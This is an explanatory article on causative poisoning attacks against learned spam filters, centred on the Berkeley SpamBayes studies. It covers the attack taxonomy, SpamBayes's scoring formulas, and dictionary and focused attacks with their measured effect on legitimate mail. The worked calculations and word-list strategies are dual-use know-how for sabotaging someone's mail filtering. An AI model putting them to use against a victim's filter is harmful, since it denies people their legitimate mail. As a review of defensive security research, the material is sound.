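# Indiscriminate and targeted poisoning of learned spam filters

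## Background: filters that learn from mail, and the ways to attack them

A spam filter separates legitimate email from unsolicited bulk email, usually advertising. Many filters learn to do this from labeled messages, by finding which words, web addresses and header details go with each label. Since anyone can send email, anyone can try to slip misleading examples into the training data. Poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the learned classifier errs in a way the attacker wants. An indiscriminate attack aims to cause errors on a broad class of messages, such as all of a firm's ordinary correspondence, while a targeted attack aims at one message or a narrow type of message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested both attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, and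 found it vulnerable to each.

### Why filters learn, and keep learning

Hand-written rules can catch spam too, and SpamAssassin combines them with a learned component, but fixed rules become outdated as spam changes. Newsome, Karp and Song note in *Paragraph* (2006) that spam was often a plain sales pitch before automatic classification became common. Once filters spread, senders had a reason to disguise it. Legitimate mail also changes over time, and a learned filter can adapt to both kinds of change if someone retrains it. Nelson's Berkeley dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes two typical users: an organisation that filters mail for many people and retrains periodically, perhaps weekly, on everything they receive, and an individual who does the same with a personal inbox.

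At some point in this loop, a person has to say which messages are spam. Newsome and colleagues describe the user as an "expensive" classifier, to be consulted sparingly to train another that takes much less effort to use.

Training of this kind assumes stationarity, meaning that future mail will come from the same distribution as the training mail. If that holds, a filter that does well on the old messages should do well on the new ones. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that real data often violate this assumption even without an attacker, and that an attacker who controls some of the training mail or some of the later mail can easily violate it. Retraining every week corrects for ordinary drift in the mail, but it also gives an attacker a new chance each time to influence what the filter learns.

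### Verdicts and errors

SpamBayes labels each message as ham (legitimate mail), spam, or unsure when the evidence is not clear either way. A false positive is a ham message labeled spam, and a false negative is a spam message labeled ham. False positives do more harm. A typical user reads most of the inbox but rarely, if ever, opens the spam folder, so a false negative wastes a moment, while a false positive may never be read. A filter that blocks much legitimate mail is therefore worse than no filter for anyone who depends on email, because they have to search the spam folder for missing messages.

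Unsure verdicts are safe in small numbers but become a problem in large ones, because the user still has to deal with the messages. Nelson considers three places to put them. If they go to the spam folder, the user must sift through all the spam or risk losing ham. If they stay in the inbox, more spam arrives there. If they go to a separate folder, the user has to sift through that instead. In the extreme case, the filter labels everything unsure and saves no time, because the user sorts every message by hand.

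For this reason Nelson and colleagues consider ham labelled unsure nearly as bad as ham labelled spam. They plot two curves for their attacks, one for the share of ham that SpamBayes labels spam and one for the share it labels spam or unsure. The gap between the curves can be wide, so quoting the higher one as the share of ham sent to the spam folder overstates the attack's effect.

### Evasion and poisoning

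Most attacks on spam filters are evasion attacks, in which the spammer rewrites the spam but leaves the filter unchanged. Gregory Wittel and Felix Wu in 2004, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek in 2005, studied adding "good words", which the filter associates with ham, to a message that it would otherwise block. In a separate 2005 paper, Lowd and Meek gave an algorithm for reverse-engineering a classifier to find, among the messages it lets through, those most valuable to the spammer. Other researchers replaced strongly spam-like words with synonyms. Evasion helps only the messages that the spammer rewrites, and a heavily disguised advertisement may sell less.

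Poisoning changes the filter itself. The attacker writes messages for the training set, and after the next retraining the filter misclassifies mail that the attacker never touched. Unlike evasion by rewording, poisoning can therefore affect a stranger's letter, because it changes how the victim's filter scores the words in it.

Barreno and colleagues model evasion and poisoning as games. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns a training set X into a classifier f = H(X). In an evasion attack, the attacker chooses only the messages that f later classifies. In a poisoning attack, the attacker also shapes part of X, and so influences f. In both games, the defender's loss is a sum over the later messages, and each message adds an amount that depends on its content, its true label and the label f assigns.

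### The Berkeley taxonomy

The same group had already classified attacks on learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), using three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. That paper's running example was network intrusion detection; the 2010 article develops the scheme for mail.

*Influence* separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not. Swapping words for synonyms to get past a finished filter is exploratory. In the 2010 article's example of a causative attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur treats the two messages as identical. If the harmless one enters the training data as ham, the sales pitch is more likely to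 get through later. The attack can fail if the victim does not retrain in time or if the pitch contains a word like "Viagra" that still indicates spam after a few harmless uses.

*Security violation* concerns the kind of error an attack causes. An integrity attack produces false negatives, so spam gets in, as in the watches example. An availability attack keeps the user from legitimate mail, usually through false positives. The attacker might send messages that mix spam with ordinary words until the filter counts those words as evidence of spam. Availability attacks can also be exploratory. A spammer can put the victim's address in the "From" line of a large campaign, and the bounces, vacation auto-replies and angry responses will bury the victim's legitimate mail.

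The definition of availability has changed slightly over time. In 2006 it covered false positives and false negatives, in numbers large enough to make the system unusable. The 2008 SpamBayes study used it for false positives alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) returned to the broader definition in its list of definitions and added another violation, privacy, for attacks that extract confidential information from a learner. The narrow definition is the useful one for SpamBayes, because the 2008 attacks only marginally affected how the filter handled spam.

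*Specificity* runs from targeted attacks, such as blocking one competitor's bid, to indiscriminate ones, such as ruining the filter for all normal mail. The authors called this axis "a continuous spectrum" in 2006, and in 2010 they said that every axis is a spectrum, this one especially. For mail, the cases along it differ mainly in how much the attacker knows. An attacker may know the text of a particular message, some of its words, the jargon of the victim's trade, or only that the victim writes English, and a poisoning attack can use any of these.

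The axes also help describe the defender's losses in the game. In an availability attack the losses come from false positives, and a targeted attack concentrates them on a few messages. Both 2008 attacks are causative availability attacks and differ only in specificity.

### Forerunners in worm detection

Researchers had shown causative attacks on other learning systems before anyone tried them on SpamBayes. The most similar attacks were on systems that defended networks against worms, programs that spread by themselves from one vulnerable machine to the next. Several such systems at the time learned worm "signatures" automatically by comparing suspicious network traffic with innocent traffic and deriving a pattern to block.

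Newsome and colleagues attacked one of these, Polygraph. One of its learners built a signature from the features that all captured samples shared. In their red herring attack, the worm carries extra features that have no function, the learner adds them to the signature, and later copies avoid detection by leaving them out. Even in a scenario they describe as highly optimistic, the attack could let a worm infect 33 per cent of vulnerable hosts, when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5 per cent. They also described a correlated outlier attack on a different Polygraph learner, which is more like a spam filter. In this attack, the worm carries features of normal traffic, which leads the system to block normal traffic.

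Earlier work on Polygraph had fed it harmless samples that it misclassified as worms, which a more reliable detector at the entrance would prevent. Newsome and colleagues showed more generally that an attacker can obstruct learning even when every sample is correctly labeled. They called this attacker "delusive" and explicitly compared the problem with spam, where an adversary also writes much of the training data.

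Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok (2006) turned a similar system, Autograph, against legitimate users. Autograph picked out machines that behaved as if infected, for instance by scanning the network, and then derived blocking rules from their traffic. In what Chung and Mok named an allergy attack, the attacking machine scans the network so that Autograph suspects it, then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests to some service. Autograph learns to block those requests. The later attacks on SpamBayes have the same structure, in that the attacker deliberately gets its own traffic or mail labeled as bad and includes innocent content in it.

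Nelson and colleagues credit earlier work by Newsome and colleagues, who suggested that their attacks would also work against Bayesian spam filters, but note that some of its assumptions do not fit SpamBayes. For example, Newsome and colleagues assumed that the learner uses only features that indicate the malicious class, whereas SpamBayes also uses features that indicate legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues add that the earlier work did not evaluate the correlated outlier attack against a real system.

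### The 2008 study: motives and assumptions

Blaine Nelson, Marco Barreno, Fuching Jack Chi, Anthony Joseph, Benjamin Rubinstein, Udam Saini, Charles Sutton, J. D. Tygar and Kai Xia, all at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the 2008 paper. They chose SpamBayes because it relies on learning alone, was known to academics, and had more than 700,000 downloads. BogoFilter and the learned part of SpamAssassin use the same underlying algorithm and differ chiefly in how they split a message into tokens, the words and other strings that a filter treats as single features. The researchers expected their attacks to work on these filters too, though less strongly where, as in SpamAssassin, the learned score is only one component of the decision, but they did not test this.

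An attacker may want a filter to block legitimate mail for one of two reasons. A spammer may want users to lose so many legitimate messages that they switch the filter off or start reading through the spam folder, since they will see the advertisements either way. A company competing for a contract may want to keep its rivals' bids from reaching the client, and can send the client spam full of the names of the rivals, their products and their employees. Nelson adds the case of a business owner who wants a competitor to miss orders from customers. The bidder and the business owner want the victim to keep trusting the filter, so the two motives call for quite different attacks.

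The attacks depend on what the authors call the contamination assumption, which is that the attacker can get some messages into the victim's training set. The assumption has two restrictions. The attacker may write anything in the body of a message but cannot freely choose its headers, the lines that record sender, route and format. The attack messages also always enter training as spam. To follow the header restriction in the experiments, the authors gave each attack message either an empty header or the complete header of a randomly chosen spam message. Since SpamBayes also draws tokens from headers, the attacker cannot deliberately target some of the evidence in a legitimate message.

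Neither restriction favours the attacker, and according to the paper, attack messages with a ham label could enable more powerful attacks that put spam in the inbox. Nelson later lifted the labelling restriction to study such attacks. He justifies the assumption itself by the custom in security research of granting an attacker as much power as possible, because a determined attacker may find a route that nobody foresaw. The assumption is a small one for a filter that trains on all incoming mail, because the attacker only has to send the message.

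Careful labelling by hand does not protect the filter. The attack messages are unsolicited mail from unknown senders, possibly containing ordinary marketing text, so a user is right to mark them as spam. The harm comes from the other words in these messages, which the filter then treats as slightly more typical of spam. This is the delusive adversary described in the worm papers, with the user as the honest labeller.

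Keeping attack messages out of the training data would help, but it is a different task from labelling them. Nelson and colleagues set aside the possibility that a user inspects the training data and removes suspicious messages. They argue that attackers could evade such checks by adjusting the size and wording of their messages, and they decline to pursue that arms race. This seems reasonable for the targeted attack, whose messages can be short, but harder to justify for the indiscriminate attack. One version of that attack puts an English dictionary of 98,568 words into every message, and nobody who opened one would mistake it for ordinary spam.

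### Later versions of the study

The work first appeared at a USENIX workshop on large-scale exploits and was then revised several times. *Misleading Learners*, a book chapter by Nelson and colleagues (2009), added a third attack, which gets spam into the victim's inbox. The 2010 journal article by Barreno and colleagues used SpamBayes as the worked example for the taxonomy. Nelson's dissertation, from the same year, gives the fullest account. Nelson reran the targeted experiments for it with a changed design, so its figures do not measure quite the same thing as those from 2008. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on adversarial machine learning, covers the same material.

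The versions sometimes disagree, even on the main claim. In the 2008 abstract, the attacker controls 1 per cent of the training messages, but in the abstract of *Misleading Learners* it is 1 per cent of the *spam* training messages. If half the training set were spam, the later wording would halve the number of messages the attacker needs. The experiments support the earlier wording, since the authors added 101 attack messages to 10,000 others.

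### The test mail

Those 10,000 messages came from the public TREC 2005 spam corpus. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a series of evaluations under the US standards institute NIST. NIST's *Overview* of the 2005 spam track lists Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam of the University of Waterloo as its coordinators. The track simulated a filter in use. According to Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, each filter received messages one at a time in chronological order, gave a verdict and a score, and then immediately received the true label, which human assessors had settled.

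The public corpus holds 92,189 messages, of which 52,790 are spam and 39,399 ham, according to the University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus*. It builds on the email of Enron, the failed energy company, and its makers had to add spam from elsewhere. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) explains how they altered the added spam so that it seemed to have reached the same recipients, through the same mail servers, in the same period. They worried that a filter might recognise the added spam by traces of these changes, but the results gave no sign that any did. When labelling the messages, they did not accept a user's silence as proof of a correct verdict, and they kept the messages that were hard to classify, because dropping them would have biased the test.

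The corpus is imperfect for poisoning experiments because its makers removed many attachments, so its messages may be shorter than real ones. Nelson reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the ham messages exceed 5,000 tokens, but warns against drawing conclusions from that about filtering out oversized mail. The Berkeley group's sampling is another weakness. They drew inboxes at random, with the proportion of spam set in advance at a half or three quarters, which discards the time order that the corpus preserves. Their experiments therefore measure the effect of one round of training on a contaminated batch, but not of successive weeks of retraining, when new legitimate mail might dilute the poison or more attack messages might add to it.

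## How SpamBayes scores mail, and how attack messages change the scores

SpamBayes learns only counts from its training set. It counts the ham and spam messages and, for each token, how many of each contain it. Fixed formulas turn these counts into token scores, and the token scores of a new message into a message score. An attacker can change only the counts, so anyone can calculate how a contaminated batch of training mail affects the scores.

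### From messages to counts

SpamBayes first splits a message into tokens. According to *Background Reading*, the project's own account of its methods, the filter takes words from the message text and discards images and most of the HTML formatting. The developers dropped the formatting because HTML codes tend to occur together, so a filter trained on HTML spam penalised any legitimate message in HTML. Header tokens include the name of their header, and some are derived quantities, such as the number of recipients rounded to a power of two. The developers found that using either bodies or headers alone was enough to build a very good classifier, and that using both was best.

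SpamBayes records whether a token occurs in a message, but not how often or where. An attacker therefore gains nothing by repeating a word, and a list with each word once works as well as fluent prose containing the same words. Nelson notes that the order of training doesn't affect the scores either, and that they are the same whether the filter trains on all the messages at once or one by one. A hundred attack messages spread over a month have the same effect as a hundred on one day, provided they all end up in the training set.

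Nelson's dissertation writes N⁽ˢ⁾ and N⁽ʰ⁾ for the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and n⁽ˢ⁾ and n⁽ʰ⁾ for the numbers of those that contain a given token. From these four counts comes a raw token score:

P⁽ˢ⁾ = N⁽ʰ⁾n⁽ˢ⁾ / (N⁽ʰ⁾n⁽ˢ⁾ + N⁽ˢ⁾n⁽ʰ⁾)

*A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (Robinson, 2003) gives a version of the formula that is easier to read. It divides the fraction of spam messages that contain the token by the sum of that fraction and the corresponding fraction for ham. A token found in 1 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of ham gets 0.5, however many spam and ham messages there are.

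This amounts to assuming that half of all mail is spam. Robinson did this deliberately, because one person's inbox may hold 10 per cent spam and another's 90 per cent, and he wanted a message's score to depend on its own contents, not on the proportion of spam in the inbox. He reported that the assumption worked well in practice. The SpamBayes developers were slightly less satisfied with its consequences, and warned that the filter works best when trained on roughly equal numbers of ham and spam and gets worse as the imbalance grows.

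### Smoothing

Raw scores are unreliable for rare tokens. A word that has occurred once, in a spam message, has a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. Robinson's remedy was to mix the raw score with a neutral guess:

q = (s / (s + n)) · x + (n / (s + n)) · P⁽ˢ⁾

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the token, x is the score guessed for a token never seen in training, and s is the weight of that guess. With the dissertation's values, x = 0.5 and s = 1, the guess counts as much as one message. The word that appeared in a single spam message gets 0.75 instead of 1, and a word with no history gets 0.5.

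Those were Robinson's suggested starting values. At the time of a developers' mailing-list message headed *Give up on*, the software used a weight of 0.45, which gives its counts somewhat more influence. The message describes the counts as a guess based only on the training mail, and reliable only to the extent that the training mail predicts future mail. It also mentions an experimental setting that changed the weight of the counts when ham and spam were out of balance.

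Smoothing prevents one simple attack. Without it, a token seen only in ham would have a score of 0, and since the next step multiplies scores together, a single such token could keep a spam message out of the spam folder. Smoothing protects against having too little evidence, but not against false evidence, because its guess has the weight of one message and a hundred planted messages would outweigh it.

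### From token scores to a verdict

To score a new message, SpamBayes uses at most 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. Tim Peters, one of the filter's developers, explained on the project's mailing list that ignoring these tokens had improved accuracy in most tests, and that counting every word would leave "an exploitable hole in the scoring" (*Back to language issue (long)*, 2003). Unknown words have a score of 0.5, so padding a message with gibberish does not change its score, though it does enlarge the filter's database. Nelson also credits the selection of tokens with making it harder to outweigh a message's spam-like words with ham-like ones.

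Fisher's method, a standard way to combine the results of several statistical tests, then merges the selected scores. Multiply them together and take −2 times the logarithm of the product. If the scores were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result would follow a chi-square distribution with 2τ degrees of freedom, where τ is the number of tokens. Writing F for the cumulative distribution function of that distribution, the two halves of the message score are:

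S = 1 − F(−2 Σ log q)

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ log(1 − q))

and the message score itself is

I = (S + 1 − H) / 2

The dissertation's appendix gives a formula for S that needs no statistical tables. If p is the product of the token scores, then S = p · Σ (−log p)ʲ / j!, summed from j = 0 to τ − 1. H is computed the same way, with each token score q replaced by 1 − q. For a message with one usable token, I is that token's score.

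The words in a message are not independent. Robinson gave the example that a message with the name of a friend who programs in Python is also more likely to contain "Python". He called the independence hypothesis a "straw dog", chosen so that a real message would contradict it in one direction or the other. Changing a token's score from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the product of the scores ten times smaller, while changing it from 0.51 to 0.501 hardly alters the product. S is therefore dominated by scores near 0 and falls sharply when a message contains strongly ham-like tokens. H falls sharply when it contains strongly spam-like ones. The message score approaches 1 only if S stays high and H falls.

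If both fall, the score ends up near 0.5. Robinson's example is a spam message that a friend forwards during a conversation about spam. The earlier Graham scheme handled such cases poorly. According to the SpamBayes project, it gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, including those it misclassified.

By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if its score is at most 0.15, spam if its score is above 0.9, and unsure if its score is in between. Users can change both thresholds. The Berkeley papers give these default values, but Baxter (2003), in *changing various Options settings*, listed 0.20 and 0.90 as settings in an early version of the software. Under the older setting, a ham message with a score between 0.15 and 0.20 would still have reached the inbox.

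In 2008 Nelson and colleagues followed Robinson in using H for what the dissertation calls S, and S for what it calls H. They also reversed the signs in the last formula, so the message score is the same.

### What 101 attack messages do

Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages that all contain the same list of words and are all trained as spam. Attack messages now make up 1 per cent of the training set, and this percentage is called the poison share. N⁽ˢ⁾ rises to 5,101, and n⁽ˢ⁾ rises by 101 for every token on the list.

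Before the attack, a token that appears in 50 ham and 5 spam messages has a raw score of 5/55, or 0.091, and a smoothed score of 0.098. The attack raises its spam count to 106, its raw score to 530,000/785,050, or 0.675, and its smoothed score to 0.674. The table gives the smoothed scores for this token and four others, with a smaller attack of ten messages for comparison.

| Occurrences before the attack | Score before | After 10 attack messages | After 101 attack messages |
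|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 2 ham, 0 spam | 0.167 | 0.807 | 0.976 |
| 50 ham, 5 spam | 0.098 | 0.234 | 0.674 |
| 100 ham, 10 spam | 0.095 | 0.169 | 0.521 |
| 2,500 ham, 500 spam | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.191 |

The second and last tokens began with the same score, but the second token's score was based on two messages and the last token's on 3,000. The attack turns the rarer token into strong evidence of spam and barely changes the score of the common one. SpamBayes would have ignored a word new to the filter before the attack, but now treats it as about the strongest possible sign of spam.

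A token scores above 0.5 when it appears in a larger fraction of spam than of ham. The 101 attack messages make up just under 2 per cent of the spam in the new training set, so they are enough to raise the score of any listed word above 0.5 if it occurs in less than about 2 per cent of the victim's ham, even when real spam never contains it. People seldom write most of the words they know, which largely explains why so small a share of poison can matter.

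The token seen in 100 ham and 10 spam messages now scores 0.521, inside the range that SpamBayes ignores. The filter has lost good evidence for ham, which makes it less accurate even though the token does not count as evidence of spam.

Before the attack, a message with ten usable tokens, each seen in 50 ham and 5 spam messages, has an S of 0.0007 and an H very close to 1. Its score is about 0.0004, so the filter classifies it as ham. After the 101-message attack, S is 0.993 and H is 0.318, which gives a score of 0.84. The filter marks the message as unsure because its ten tokens, now at 0.674 each, no longer suggest ham but together are not convincing evidence of spam. With 200 attack messages, the score would be 0.98 and the message would go to the spam folder. Even with 101 attack messages, a longer message would score higher, at about 0.96 for one with 150 such tokens.

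Ten tokens like the rare one would raise a message's score from 0.008 to almost 1, while ten like the very common one would raise it only to 0.016. Five of each would raise it to 0.83, so the rare tokens outweigh the common ones.

The attacker does not need to include every token in a message, but including half may not be enough. If only five of the ten tokens in the first message are on the attacker's list, the message's score rises to 0.11 and it is still ham, because the other five tokens keep scores near 0 and keep S low. With six on the list, the score is 0.23, which is unsure. Tokens from headers that the attacker cannot imitate also help protect a message by keeping S low.

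The scores of tokens left off the list drift slightly towards ham. Their counts are unchanged, but N⁽ˢ⁾ has grown, so they now occur in a smaller fraction of spam. A token with 50 ham and 5 spam occurrences goes from 0.098 to 0.097 if the attacker omits it, and an evenly balanced one falls only from 0.5 to 0.495. Nelson and colleagues plotted token scores before and after a real attack on individual messages, and found that the scores of included tokens typically rose a good deal while those of omitted tokens fell a little.

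The message and the thresholds have not changed. The filter has new values for the words in the message, and this has moved the decision boundary, the line between possible messages the filter accepts and those it blocks, past the message.

Nelson traces the weakness to two assumptions in SpamBayes. The filter estimates each token's score separately, from the presence of that token alone, so it cannot detect that the scores of 90,000 words all rose because of the same hundred messages. It also labels a message using only the tokens present in it. A rare token's score therefore depends on the few messages that contained it, and is easy to change. Nelson tried to derive the whole procedure from an ordinary probability model of messages, tokens and labels, but could not find one that fits. He doubts that the quantity SpamBayes implicitly minimises is suitable for detecting spam.

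### Choosing the words

An attacker choosing which words to send faces what Nelson calls an inherent trade-off. The scores of rare words change most, but any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message. On the counts above, the token seen in two ham messages would occur in about one legitimate message in 2,500, and the one seen in 50 would occur in one in 100. The very common token would occur in every second message but would have almost no effect there.

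Nelson and colleagues turn the question into an optimisation problem. The attacker has beliefs about the next legitimate message, expressed as a list p of probabilities, one for each token. The attacker picks the set of tokens a to put in an attack message, the victim trains on it as spam, and then a legitimate message x̂ arrives. The aim is to make its expected message score as large as possible:

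maximise over a: E[Iₐ(x̂)], with x̂ drawn according to p

Iₐ is the message score that the filter gives after training on the attack message. Two properties of SpamBayes make it much easier to choose the words in the attack. Given a fixed number of attack messages, adding one token to them doesn't change the score of any other token. And raising a token's score generally raises the score of every message that contains it. If both hold without exception, the attacker can consider each word separately instead of comparing combinations, and should always include it. Including a word that never appears in the victim's mail neither helps nor hurts the attack.

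The best attack message therefore contains every possible token, including all words, names, misspellings and symbols. No one can send such a message, and the messages an attacker can send depend on what the attacker knows. Of the two attacks in the 2008 study, one is for an attacker who knows little and the other is for an attacker who knows a lot.

An attacker who knows nothing about the next message gives every token the same probability of appearing in it. The optimal attack is then to send every possible token. The nearest practical substitute is the dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends a very large vocabulary that the victim is likely to draw on, such as an English dictionary. If the attacker knows the next message word for word, its tokens have probability 1 and all others have probability 0. Sending every token would still be optimal, but so would the focused attack, which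 uses only the tokens in that message and is therefore far shorter. In practice the attacker would know only some of the words, and could add others as camouflage without weakening the effect on the ones that matter.

Most real attackers would be somewhere between the two. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, treats the attacker's information as a theme of the whole subject because it affects how well an attack works and even which attacks are possible.

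The optimisation ignores message length. Since extra words carry no penalty, the best attack is, almost by construction, to include every word. An attacker limited to a thousand words would have to choose which thousand to send. Nelson and colleagues thought an optimal attack could be derived under such a constraint, but left it to future work. The choice of objective would also matter more with a word limit. Expected score is not the same as the chance of being blocked, since a message whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.8 is classified as unsure both before and after. When the attacker can include every word, the same list maximises both, but under a word limit the two objectives might require different lists.

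### Exceptions

The argument is that including a token raises its score, and that a higher token score raises the message score. Both steps have exceptions, which Nelson works out in an appendix to the dissertation.

The odd case in the first step comes from the fixed assumption that half of mail is spam. Suppose a training set has vastly more spam than ham, and a token has occurred once, in ham. One occurrence among so few ham messages is strong evidence of ham, and only smoothing toward a neutral guess keeps the token's score as high as 0.25. If the attacker now includes the token, it still appears in only a tiny fraction of the spam, so its raw score stays close to 0. But because the token has now occurred in more messages, the neutral guess carries less weight, and the smoothed score can fall below 0.25, which makes the token look more like ham than it did before the attack.

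With the default settings, and for the tokens most prone to this effect, it requires that

N⁽ˢ⁾ + k > N⁽ʰ⁾ · (4 + 3k)

where k is the number of attack messages and N⁽ˢ⁾ is the spam count before they arrive. A single attack message needs more than seven spam messages for every ham message. For 101 the ratio is 307 to one, or over 1.5 million spam messages against 5,000 ham. Nelson disregards the effect from there on, and states that none of his experiments met the condition. The margin was thin at one end: his most lopsided setting had nine spam messages for each ham, and with two attack messages, the smallest number he lists for it, the ratio would have had to exceed ten. An ordinary surplus of spam has a plainer effect, which is to make the attacker's share of the spam smaller. With 2,500 ham and 7,500 spam messages, 101 attack messages tip words that occur in fewer than about 1.3 per cent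 of ham, where the balanced training set gave 2 per cent.

The second step fails more easily. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues wrote that the message score never falls when a token score rises. The dissertation proves this only for a simplified filter that uses every token in a message. In that filter, raising one token's score raises the product of the scores, which never lowers S. By the same reasoning H never rises, so the message score I cannot fall. The real filter ignores tokens with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so a token enters the calculation when its score leaves that band and drops out when its score moves into it.

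A message with two usable tokens, scored 0.02 and 0.39, has a message score of 0.07. If an attack raises the second token's score to 0.45, SpamBayes ignores that token, and the message score drops to 0.02 because the weak token no longer dilutes the strong one. The message score can also drop when an attack raises a token's score past the upper edge of the band, because the token becomes weak evidence of spam and dilutes stronger evidence of spam.

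These reversals are small and shrink as the message gains usable tokens. Nelson's plots show changes on the order of 0.1 when the message has one other usable token and about 0.01 when it has five. The reversals disappear once a message has more than 150 tokens outside the band, because another token then replaces the one that drops out. They also don't occur when a token crosses the whole band at once, as rare words do under a large attack.

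The dictionary and focused attacks are optimal for the simplified filter and nearly optimal for SpamBayes. To do better, an attacker would have to know the victim's future mail and search combinations of tokens for the set that raises its scores most, which Nelson considers infeasible for a real adversary. The practical attacks also include words that might lower the scores.

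## The indiscriminate attack: flooding the filter with a dictionary

How much ham a dictionary attack blocks depends mainly on which words are on the attacker's list and how many copies of the list enter the training mail.

### The word lists

Nelson and colleagues tried three versions of the dictionary attack in 2008, and Nelson added a fourth in his dissertation. One of these, the "optimal" attack, includes every possible token. It exists only in simulation, but it gives an upper limit, or very nearly one, on what a real word list could do with the same number of messages.

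The simplest real list is the English dictionary of GNU Aspell, a free spelling checker, with 98,568 words. The other lists come from Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. The Berkeley group took English postings from a collection of 140,179 compiled by the Westbury Lab at the University of Alberta and ranked the tokens by frequency. One attack uses the 90,000 most frequent tokens, and the other uses the top 25,000. An attacker could download the same postings and build the same lists.

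The dictionary messages had empty headers in 2008 and headers borrowed from real spam in the dissertation.

### Results with 10,000 messages

The main experiment used 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and ten-fold cross-validation. The researchers divided the mail into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. This would leave 9,000 messages for training each time, though the paper lists 10,000. They trained one filter on clean mail for comparison, then added attack messages in steps, raising the poison share from 0.1 per cent (about ten messages) to 10 per cent (about 1,100).

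The graphs cover that whole range, but the figures quoted in the text are for 101 attack messages, a share of 1 per cent. With that many, the attack with 90,000 Usenet words made SpamBayes misclassify 36 per cent of ham, meaning that it labelled the ham as either spam or unsure. The dissertation reports 37 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to the new headers or a fresh random sample.

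The table gives the dissertation's results, except for the 6.4, which is from the 2008 paper. The last column compares the number of tokens in the attack messages with the number in all the original mail.

| Attack | Words per message | Of these, found in the TREC mail | Ham misclassified at a 1% share | Attack tokens per original token at a 2% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal (simulated) | Every token | All | 96% | – |
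| Usenet, longer list | 90,000 | About 26,600 | 37% | 6.4 |
| Usenet, shorter list | 25,000 | Not given | 19% | 1.8 |
| Aspell | 98,568 | About 16,100 | 18% | 7 |

Even the optimal attack left 4 per cent of ham unaffected, probably short messages whose words were too common for 101 attack messages to influence much.

The longer Usenet list had fewer words than Aspell but did twice as much damage. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the slang and common misspellings in Usenet postings, which dictionaries do not contain. People write email in much the same way. Usenet postings presumably also contain more names of people and products, though Nelson and colleagues do not mention these.

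Only about 16 per cent of the Aspell words occur in the TREC corpus. The rest only made the attack messages longer. About 30 per cent of the words on the longer Usenet list occur in the corpus, because that list contains only words that people had actually used.

The shorter Usenet list matched Aspell's effect with about a quarter of the words, but it was only half as effective as the longer Usenet list. This loss was larger than the group had expected in 2008, when it suggested that an attacker could use only the most frequent words "without losing much effectiveness". The longer list adds 65,000 rarer words, whose scores change most under attack, and a message of ordinary length contains a few of them.

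The published count of words shared by the Aspell and longer Usenet lists is unreliable. The 2008 paper gives around 61,000 and the dissertation about 26,800, although both describe the same Aspell version and a Usenet list of the same length. Neither explains the difference. It could come from a change in the treatment of capitals or punctuation, or from a mix-up between shared and unshared words. An overlap of 26,800 leaves 63,200 Usenet words that Aspell lacks, which is close to the 2008 figure but not equal to it. The attack results do not depend on the overlap, which matters only for explaining them, because it determines whether a third of the Usenet list was missing from the dictionary or more than two thirds.

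### Results with smaller inboxes

In their 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues tested the attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, so a 1 per cent share is only about ten attack messages. They reported all three verdicts separately, which makes their results the most informative for the dictionary attack. The first row below comes from a filter trained on a similar number of messages, none of them attacks. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

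| Attack | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Optimal | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

For someone who gets 50 legitimate messages a day, the Usenet attack would send about 12 of them to the spam folder and mark another 14 or 15 as unsure. Without the attack, about one would be marked unsure and almost none would go to the spam folder. The authors call the result "unusable". They did not ask any users, but few people would probably keep such a filter on.

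These figures look inconsistent with the earlier ones. Under the Usenet attack, the filter misclassifies 53 per cent of ham here, compared with 37 per cent in the larger inbox. Under the Aspell attack, it misclassifies 34 or 35 per cent here, compared with 18 per cent in the larger inbox. Yet the optimal attack has about the same effect in both, at 95 and 96 per cent.

A likely reason is that a larger inbox gives the filter more evidence about the words the attacker leaves out. Suppose a word occurs in one ham message in a thousand and never in spam. In an inbox with 5,000 ham messages, it appears about five times and gets a score of 0.08, which is strong evidence of ham. With 500 ham messages, it probably appears once, for a score of 0.25, or not at all, in which case the filter ignores it. Words on the attacker's list get high scores in either inbox, so a larger inbox protects a message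 through its unlisted words. The optimal attack removes that protection by listing every word. This explanation fits the pattern, but neither publication tests it.

It seems to conflict with Nelson's statement that the size of the training set and the proportion of spam had "minimal impact" on the attacks. He bases this on comparing the 10,000-message inboxes with inboxes of 2,000 messages, 75 per cent of them spam. For the smaller inboxes he gives graphs but no figures. He describes the filter as unusable there too when attack messages make up 1 per cent of the training set, which would take about 20 messages.

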